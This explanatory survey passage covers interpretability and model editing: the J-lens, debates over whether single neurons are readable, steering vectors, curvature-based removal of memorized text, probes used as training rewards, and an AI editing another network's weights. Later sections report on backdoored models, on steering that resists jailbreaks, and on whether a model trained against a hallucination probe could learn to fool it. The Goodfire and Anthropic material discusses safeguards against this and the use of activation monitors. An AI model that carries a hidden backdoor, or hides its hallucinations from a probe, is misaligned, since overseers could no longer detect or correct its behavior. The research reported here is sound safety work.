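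The pieces can also differ from run to run. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their whole model twice, matched pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The pieces for the two Python lines were much more similar between runs.

### Concepts a model could put into words

The J-lens labels directions in a model's activations with tokens from the model's own vocabulary, so it needs no second network. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, it gives the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

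A small change to the residual stream h at one layer changes the final layer's output at that token and at later ones. The researchers calculated the derivatives that describe this effect and averaged them over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer. With U as the unembedding matrix, the lens reads an activation vector as

softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the older "logit lens", which is less reliable in early layers. Averaging matters because the derivatives for a single prompt also reflect what that prompt happens to do with a concept.

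Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. "J-space" is the set of activation vectors that can be built by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer.

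To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" direction probably wasn't just encoding the answer "8".

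The researchers also made representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, even though they made up only 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping the remainders did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

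Other interventions changed some kinds of behavior and left others alone.

| Intervention | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange "Spanish" for "French" in questions about a Spanish passage | The language the model named; the author it gave as an example (Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez) | Its ability to continue the passage in Spanish and to notice an inserted French sentence |
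| Replace line lengths in the forties with ones in the sixties | The length it reported, and the first letter of that number | Where it broke the line when continuing the text |
| Remove the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token | Questions with an intermediate step, translation, sonnet writing | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammar |

The J-space therefore seems to hold concepts that the model is reasoning with or could report, while much routine processing goes on without it. An independent project, *JLence*, has reimplemented the method on open models with up to 9 billion weights.

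An edit through the J-lens is easy to specify but unreliable. In one test, researchers replaced a concept such as France with another such as China, then asked for the capital, the language and other properties. The same swap should work for every question, but it succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, and it tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present. The basic lens also covers only concepts whose names are a single token, which probably rules out "Halden Shipping". It lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "Halden", "Lind" and "chief executive" would look the same whether the model represented Lind as taking the job or losing it.

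For factual editing, the J-lens may be most useful for questions that depend on the edited fact, such as where the chief executive of Halden Shipping was born. ROME edits often fail to change the answers to such questions. A J-lens swap acts on the intermediate step, in this case the chief executive's name. But the swap lasts for only one run. The researchers also class recall of a single fact among the tasks that can bypass the J-space, so a swap would not necessarily change the answer to "Who is the chief executive of Halden Shipping?"

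## Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders, parameter decomposition and the J-lens are all attempts to find better parts than neurons, because individual neurons seemed to have no single meaning. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. If he is right, an engineer could read and change a network's neurons directly, without first training a second network to find other parts.

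Cammarata had helped persuade the field of the opposite. *Zoom In* (2020), which he wrote with Chris Olah and others, supplied the best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He presents the new essay, about 26,000 words long, as a working hypothesis. Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it.

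### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. It activates strongly for cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which superposition seemed to explain. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata reached this reading. Researchers used to study a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur tended to appear in these images, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata made the generated images follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that made the neuron's activation most negative. Fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets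 of water from a fireboat raised the activation, while balls, wheels and round faces lowered it.

Flames and water jets are useful evidence, because nobody who believed in a "cat and car" neuron would have predicted them. But "V shape" is loose enough to fit many pictures once we have seen them.

*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later layer uses that combination, and that he never saw another circuit like it. In Leiphone's account, the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which applies to cars as well.

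Cammarata calls his alternative explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

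This would make the neuron easier to understand, but not necessarily easier to edit. An engineer who edits it to change how the model handles "iy" may also change how the model handles "do it yourself".

### Retraining the image model

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A large version had separate neurons for many kinds of car, while a small one had a single neuron for cars in general.

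In a harsher test, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were interpretable and that each covered a broader range. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks respond to a lack of space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neuron, these ten should have been hard to interpret.

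This is the best evidence in the essay, because the experiment could have produced the opposite result. It is less clear how far it applies to language models, which have to represent many more rare and specific things than image classifiers do. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of an earlier experiment on language models, reports that changing the architecture to use a different nonlinearity raised the share of neurons with a quick, clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, but may have made other features harder to find.

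Results from other image models are also mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older network, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet also predates the architectural improvements he thinks matter.

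### What does 90% measure?

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

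A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current models a neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation for a residual-stream vector x is

s = SiLU(x · g) × (x · u)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as x · u, so the neuron either adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it.

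Counting poles gives a higher score than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and even those can have two jobs in total. Neuron 4e:55 has V shapes at one pole and round shapes at the other, so it gets a perfect score when poles are counted. Counting poles makes sense for reading a network, since the sign shows which job the neuron is doing. But both poles use the same output vector, so an engineer who rewrites it for one job changes the other too.

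The figure also depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore an activation. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so lowering the threshold changes its count from one subject to several related ones. Researchers can set the threshold as a percentile or as a fraction of the strongest activation. They also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. From small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that, for strong activations, about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures.

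Some of a neuron's apparent extra jobs are errors made by interpretability tools. An automated tool attributed "unrelated jobs" to the Titanic neuron because the tool analyzed only earlier text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

Cammarata included the estimate partly because early reviewers wanted a number, and warns against treating it as precise. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much depends on the definition of a neuron's "job". It uses AI agents to group the passages that activate a neuron by meaning, and might split one neuron's passages into a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. A researcher with a broader definition could count both as one job.

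### The larger study of a language model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues, November 2026) provides firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers contains many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and a shared expert runs for every token.

At each token, the researchers kept only the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9%. So most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, positive or negative.

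An increase of 2.9% is small but not negligible. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a far smaller increase was equivalent to undoing a good part of its training. The comparison doesn't apply directly to a much larger model, but it is a reason not to treat the discarded activations as noise.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron can have a single mode even when the texts that activate it look different, since texts on different subjects can lead to the same computation. The exceptions matter for editing because someone who inspected a few typical passages would probably miss a rare mode, such as the "Tornado" mode of one neuron for Colorado. The researchers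 also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in ordinary language. A judge model used these descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated a neuron's activation token by token in passages where the neuron was highly active. When the simulated values replaced those of a deleted neuron, they recovered 73% of the damage that the test could have restored.
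- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description should do well. A harder test would use passages about Utah. False alarms are also a problem when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of every thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. The judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it correctly identifies.

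The simulation is a better test because the judge must predict how strongly the neuron fires, and the model's own predictions determine whether the result is good enough. The remaining 27% suggests that the descriptions still omit something the model uses.

These results have some independent support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

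### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Many neurons may still have several triggers. The neuron that responds to both a Gospel author and a password cracker looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. The J-lens detects only concepts the model could express in words, so it might miss a second contribution of another kind.

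Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Earlier research had suggested that a model changes how it represents concepts from one layer to the next, in which case a reader would have to learn a new code for each layer. If Shone and Dunlap's result holds widely, the direction that means "John" in one layer could also mean "John" in another, and an engineer would have some choice about which layer to change.

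### How many neurons does a model need?

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct check on the Goodfire results. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose with size in every family of models without mixture-of-experts layers.

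| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The Goodfire figure also leaves out the shared expert, which stayed fully active. With that expert included, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced that share to 12%.

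The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group has not yet tested this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

This is consistent with the finding that most activations are weak and matter little, but it makes that finding less useful to a reader. Even with a perfect description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, a person would have to follow 286,000 of them to account for one token.

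### A hunch, and less than 0.01%

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the October essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an *MIT Technology Review* article. For language models, that description was fair at the time, since Cammarata himself called the audits preliminary. The November study is much more than a hunch, but its measurements do not directly establish the 90% figure. inneratom-ai plan to test that figure with a labeling study.

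Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI safe, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. A number this precise is hard to check without an agreed unit of understanding. But it could be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because labeling a part is different from knowing how the parts work together. The results above also cover only MLP neurons, not attention. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. On this point, the count of 286,000 neurons per token supports Hilton's view.

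Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture, and he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a writer known as testingthewaters questions whether the findings apply to unusual text, such as jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Average loss can stay low while predictions on rare text get much worse. The judge model was able to write record-breaking passages, which shows that the descriptions work beyond the original collection, but only for the neuron's known function. The objection remains open because an important reason to read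 a network is to anticipate behavior that nobody has seen.

Interpretability methods can also find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions in the same model, which is a useful control, but tests on an untrained model would address the problem more directly. This problem is less likely to explain the simulation result, because a meaningless description shouldn't repair a damaged model.

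Readable neurons wouldn't disprove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons, so evidence about polysemanticity doesn't settle whether a model uses superposition. Even if every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B had exactly one meaning, their outputs would overlap, because all 442,368 of them write to a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions.

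### Is a readable neuron a safe place to edit?

A neuron's input vectors determine when it activates, and its output vector determines what it adds to the model's internal state. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that switches on only in certain contexts. They found that neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as vectors trained for steering. An engineer who wants to steer a model toward a concept can probably find a suitable neuron already in the network.

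There is better evidence that people can read a neuron's content (what it writes when it fires) than its address (what makes it fire), and a safe edit depends on both. To change only one of the facts that use the "John" neuron, an engineer would have to alter when the neuron fires. That requires knowing all its triggers, including those that activate it weakly, rarely or with the opposite sign. A description that is right 95% of the time when tested against random text is not accurate enough for that.

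Large changes to a single neuron can make its content turn up in answers where it doesn't belong. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's neurons up and down in turn and asked the model, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." The pushes were often longer than the typical residual-stream vector, and the project used only one question, so the results are weak evidence about small, careful edits.

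A small edit to one neuron may instead achieve too little. A model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, so rewriting the one that contributes most to the output "Anna Berg" could still leave the model naming Berg as the head of Halden Shipping. Rewriting all of them would risk changing the model's output on many other facts. A readable neuron is therefore a good place to start looking, but its label doesn't make it safe to change.

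Neuron descriptions might be more useful for checking edits made by other methods. Each column of the matrix that ROME changes is one neuron's output vector, and the formula gives exactly how much each column changes. An engineer could list the neurons whose outputs an edit changes most, read their descriptions and test the model on those subjects. If the list for Halden's new chief executive included a neuron for Norwegian ports, questions about Norwegian ports would be a better locality test than random ones.

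## Can abilities and habits be edited as well as facts?

A fact supplies everything that ROME's formula needs. The subject's name gives the key, and the single right answer is the target in the search for a value. An ability such as long division has no subject name or single right answer to use. A habit such as a cheerful tone is even harder to specify, because countless replies are cheerful.

Abilities and habits also share neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looked for the neurons behind safe behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, and for those behind helpfulness and reasoning. It identified about 5% of all neurons as safety neurons. The most important ones overlapped heavily with those for helpfulness, but not with those for reasoning. When the researchers gave the shared neurons the activations that go with helpfulness, the models became less safe, and the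 activations that go with safety made them less helpful. A neuron can't have two activations at once, so an engineer who edits a shared neuron for one habit may weaken the other.

Permanent edits to abilities tend to be large. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the weights researchers update are often spread over several layers, and changing a broad ability can mean updating whole attention heads, MLP layers or transformer blocks.

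### Steering with a difference of averages

The simplest way to change a habit leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations at run time. To make this *steering vector* for a cheerful tone, an engineer would:

1. Write two sets of texts with the same content, one cheerful and one plain.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Average the vectors for each set, then subtract the plain average from the cheerful one to get the steering vector v.
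4. While the model writes a reply, replace the residual stream h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and the averages are (2, 0.5, 3) for the cheerful texts and (0, 0.5, 2) for the plain ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0, 1). The second number cancels because it is the same in both sets, as it should if it reflects content they share. But if the third number tracks length, and the cheerful texts were longer, the vector will also make replies longer. A steering vector captures every average difference between the two sets, including differences the engineer didn't notice.

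Steering is similar to weight editing. Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as adding a constant to a layer's output, and an engineer could store that constant permanently. A rank-one edit also adds a fixed vector, but the vector's strength depends on the incoming activations, so ROME in effect steers the model only when it processes a particular name. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, makes the same point about GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small Qwen model that kept repeating itself.

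### Side effects

Steering works best for habits that are easy to describe. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built vectors for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, without contrasting texts, using the J-lens directions of a few words that describe the desired behavior. The vectors worked well for making the model write in capitals or speak strangely. They were brittle for complex behaviors that a few words can't capture, and they tended to cause hallucinations (false statements the model makes up).

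Editing a direction may not change a habit even if the direction's label fits it. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of features with similar-looking labels. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when the researchers turned it down. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed related to blue.

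In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in *Ghost Hunt* to switch off a more deeply trained habit. They steered 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. A direction that earlier research had used to detect such models worked no better than random directions. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who knew the trigger would have little need to search for the backdoor. They also found that steering can leave a model able to pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test but unable to write a sensible paragraph, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that an edit to a habit is safe.

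A larger α doesn't always give more of the same habit, and the sum of two steering vectors doesn't always give both habits, although engineers usually expect both. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a vector that produced four different behaviors at four strengths, including a negative tone at one of them. In another experiment, two vectors each produced their own behavior, but their sum produced an unrelated third one.

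Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these properties, so the results don't show that doubling an ordinary cheerfulness vector will make it steer the model toward something else. Hewitt replies that a difference of averages is no more natural than a trained vector, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. The experiments do show that these rules can fail, which is reason enough to test a steering vector at the exact strength and in the exact combination people will use.

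### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

An engineer who wants cheerful replies could also just ask for them in the prompt. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared these options in a benchmark called AxBench. They used a model to judge whether each answer expressed the requested concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. On two of Google's Gemma models, prompting did best, fine-tuning came second, and methods that steer the model by changing its activations did worse. Later that year, the group narrowed the gap by training steering vectors in a better way. Steering also had an advantage in suppressing concepts, because it kept working against jailbreak prompts that got around written instructions.

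Hewitt reports that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than vectors computed as differences of averages, and do less harm to the quality of the text. But training them requires examples of the desired behavior.

An engineer may be able to skip training steering vectors, since Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' own output vectors steer about as well as trained ones. In several open-weight models, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and J-lens readings of the neurons' outputs.

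Using neurons in this way saves effort but doesn't improve control. In AxBench, prompting worked better than trained steering vectors, so neurons that only match those vectors may not work better than a well-written instruction. The same neurons were less competitive at detecting harmful text. They did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

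Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in some fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Researchers had deliberately trained these models to have bad habits, including backdoors and broad misbehavior learned from a narrow kind of bad example. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in earlier training, and that the changed neurons help an auditor find the hidden behavior. If new habits are generally built partly from existing functions, they would be easier to spot in the weights but harder to remove without affecting whatever else uses those functions.

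### Separating memorized text from reasoning

Steering acts on one habit at a time. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a whole kind of behavior, reciting training text word for word, from the weights while leaving reasoning intact.

Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. Suppose that moving the weights a small distance ε in some direction raises the loss by about ½cε². Then c is the curvature in that direction, and when c is high, even a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

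For a single memorized passage, some directions are sharply curved, because the model needs precise weights to reproduce the exact words. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for all the others. Averaged over the passages, each direction's curvature is only 0.1. A direction used for grammar might have a curvature of just 1 for every passage, so its average is also 1. On average, then, the directions used for memorization are flatter than the shared ones.

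A model has far too many weights for anyone to calculate all these curvatures exactly, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they collected two sets of vectors from about 20 million tokens of text: the activations a that enter the matrix, and the gradients g, which show how the loss responds to its outputs. They averaged the products aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G. With vⱼ and μⱼ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A, and uᵢ and λᵢ for those of G, the weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

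W = sum of (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ over all i and j

The estimated curvature of each piece is λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public.

The edit removed most of the recitation. Given the opening of a memorized passage, the original model continued it exactly 99.9% of the time, and the edited model did so 3.4% of the time. On famous historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off, did nearly as well on the first set (6.0%), but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The curvature method needed such examples only to choose which layers to edit.

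General prediction suffered somewhat, with perplexity on ordinary text rising from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

| Kind of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

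The model's accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, but fell far more on rare ones. On the chief executives of companies, it fell by 78%. An edit meant to remove memorized passages could therefore easily also remove rare facts, such as who runs Halden Shipping.

The losses in mathematics came specifically from errors in calculation. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same test hardly changed.

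Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may have memorized sums much as it memorized quotations, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Either would put arithmetic in the flat directions that the edit deletes, and the activations for arithmetic problems did draw heavily on those directions. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If the second is, the edit removes whatever the model rarely uses, whether or not it is memorized, and "memorization" and "reasoning" are imperfect names for the two groups of weights.

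It is also not certain how much measuring curvature helps. A cruder edit, which deleted the weakest components of certain matrices without measuring curvature, left 3.0% of the memorized passages and 17.5% of the quotations in the same model, with slightly lower perplexity. Measuring curvature had a clearer advantage in other models. In a smaller OLMo model, the curvature-based edit left 28% of the quotations, compared with 40% for the cruder one. The researchers also trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its pictures, which it could only memorize. Deleting flat directions cut its use of the memorized labels from 82% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7%. The cruder edit raised accuracy only to 67.8%.

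### A probe as the reward

An engineer can use interpretability to decide what training should reward, instead of calculating a change to the weights. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Hallucinations are harder to score because somebody has to look up every claim.

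Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this checking with probes, the small classifiers that read a model's activations. Earlier research had found that activations carry information about whether a claim is false even when the model goes on to state it. Prasad and colleagues collected long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the claims with the help of web searches. They then trained four probes for use in three steps:

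1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a suitable sentence.
3. The remaining two probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores become the reward.

In an answer about the actress Grace Kelly, for example, the model invented a family estate called "Kylemore Manor", then added a correction that no such estate existed. The probes were good but far from perfect, ranking a random positive example above a random negative one between 88% and 94% of the time.

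Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of 360 training steps at about $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. On 999 new prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model and did no worse on standard benchmarks.

Editing the model's weights had a real but modest effect. Most of this improvement came from using probes to correct the model's answers while it was running. Goodfire attributes about 10 of the 58 percentage points to the trained model making fewer false claims. It attributes another 35 to corrections inserted into the answer as the model wrote it, which kept the model from building on its own mistakes, and 12.5 to fixing individual claims. The full system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the one the probes scored highest. With the same monitoring and inserted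 corrections but no new training, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31%.

### Can the model learn to fool the probe?

Training against a probe can make the probe unreliable. If training rewards a model when the probe detects no hallucination, the model could stop hallucinating, or it could keep hallucinating with activations that the probe no longer recognizes. The second outcome would be worse than no training, because the engineer would see no sign of hallucination in a model that still made things up. Thomas McGrath of Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way.

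To keep the model from learning to evade the reward probes, Goodfire runs them on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text that the model in training writes. The probes use only the copy's activations during training, so the model in training can raise its score only by writing different text. McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. The original probes also worked equally well on the trained model's activations, which they would not have done if training had moved the relevant information to where they couldn't detect it.

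The frozen copy prevents one way of fooling the probes, but the model could still learn to write corrections that they wrongly rate as good, perhaps because the corrections sound specific and confident. Prasad and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a simple probe gives a model less to exploit than the large reward models in common use. But the evidence so far comes from one habit in one fairly small model. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, agreed that the techniques are immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today.

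A broader objection is that if developers train models against probes, they may lose an independent check on the result. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic increasingly wants monitors that, like probes, read activations, because its newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. McGrath proposes using tools that need little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for testing. He concedes that the two sets can't be entirely independent, since the most successful interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and training that defeats one tool might defeat the others too.

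## Can one AI model edit the weights of another?

In the edits described so far, people chose the formula, the layers and the training examples. In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues left most of these choices to a language model. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to identify them, repair them or write new ones from scratch. Astra could not calculate gradients or train anything. The researchers call this weight-space programming and predict that language models will soon optimize networks by reasoning about their weights.

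The resources available to Astra varied a lot across the eight experiments. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, calls the write-up misleading because it presents different techniques as one ability. Astra read raw weights as text in only three experiments, on networks with at most 172,000 weights. With language models, it wrote Python programs to analyze the weights, as a human engineer would.

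*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) rates the evidence from the experiments as strong if the researchers measured the results over many trials, and as weak if the results rest on a few correct answers to toy problems.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result | Maier's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Weights as text | 4 of 4 correct | Weak |
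| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Weights as text | 3 of 3 correct | Weak |
| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct | Weak |
| Repair a game controller | 172,000 | Weights as text, one recorded failure | Success rate from 0% to 100% | Strong |
| Write networks that play simple video games | 20,000 | The rules | Beat the longest-trained rival in 1 of 3 games | Strong |
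| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 test runs | Beat small trained networks | Strong |
| Pick out a flattering model | 270 million | Python, later also attention patterns | 0 of 4, then 3 of 3 | Weak |
| Make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics | About 800 million | Python, up to 50 test runs | Score from 7.9% to 48.1% | Strong |

Maier also credits the researchers with releasing complete logs of every experiment, which let others scrutinize the Qwen result within days.

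### Reading raw weights

Astra assigned 99% confidence to one of the game-playing networks having learned Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to hit a ball. It based this on the weights for the player's own position, which were concentrated along the bottom row of the grid. But the researchers had labeled the network's inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input corresponded to one square of the grid.

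In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to turn the first layer's weights into a map of the grid. He thinks anyone who saw the maps could name at least three of the four games. Astra did the arithmetic without running any code, which would be hard for any person but doesn't require a frontier model. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller model to interpret one of these networks.

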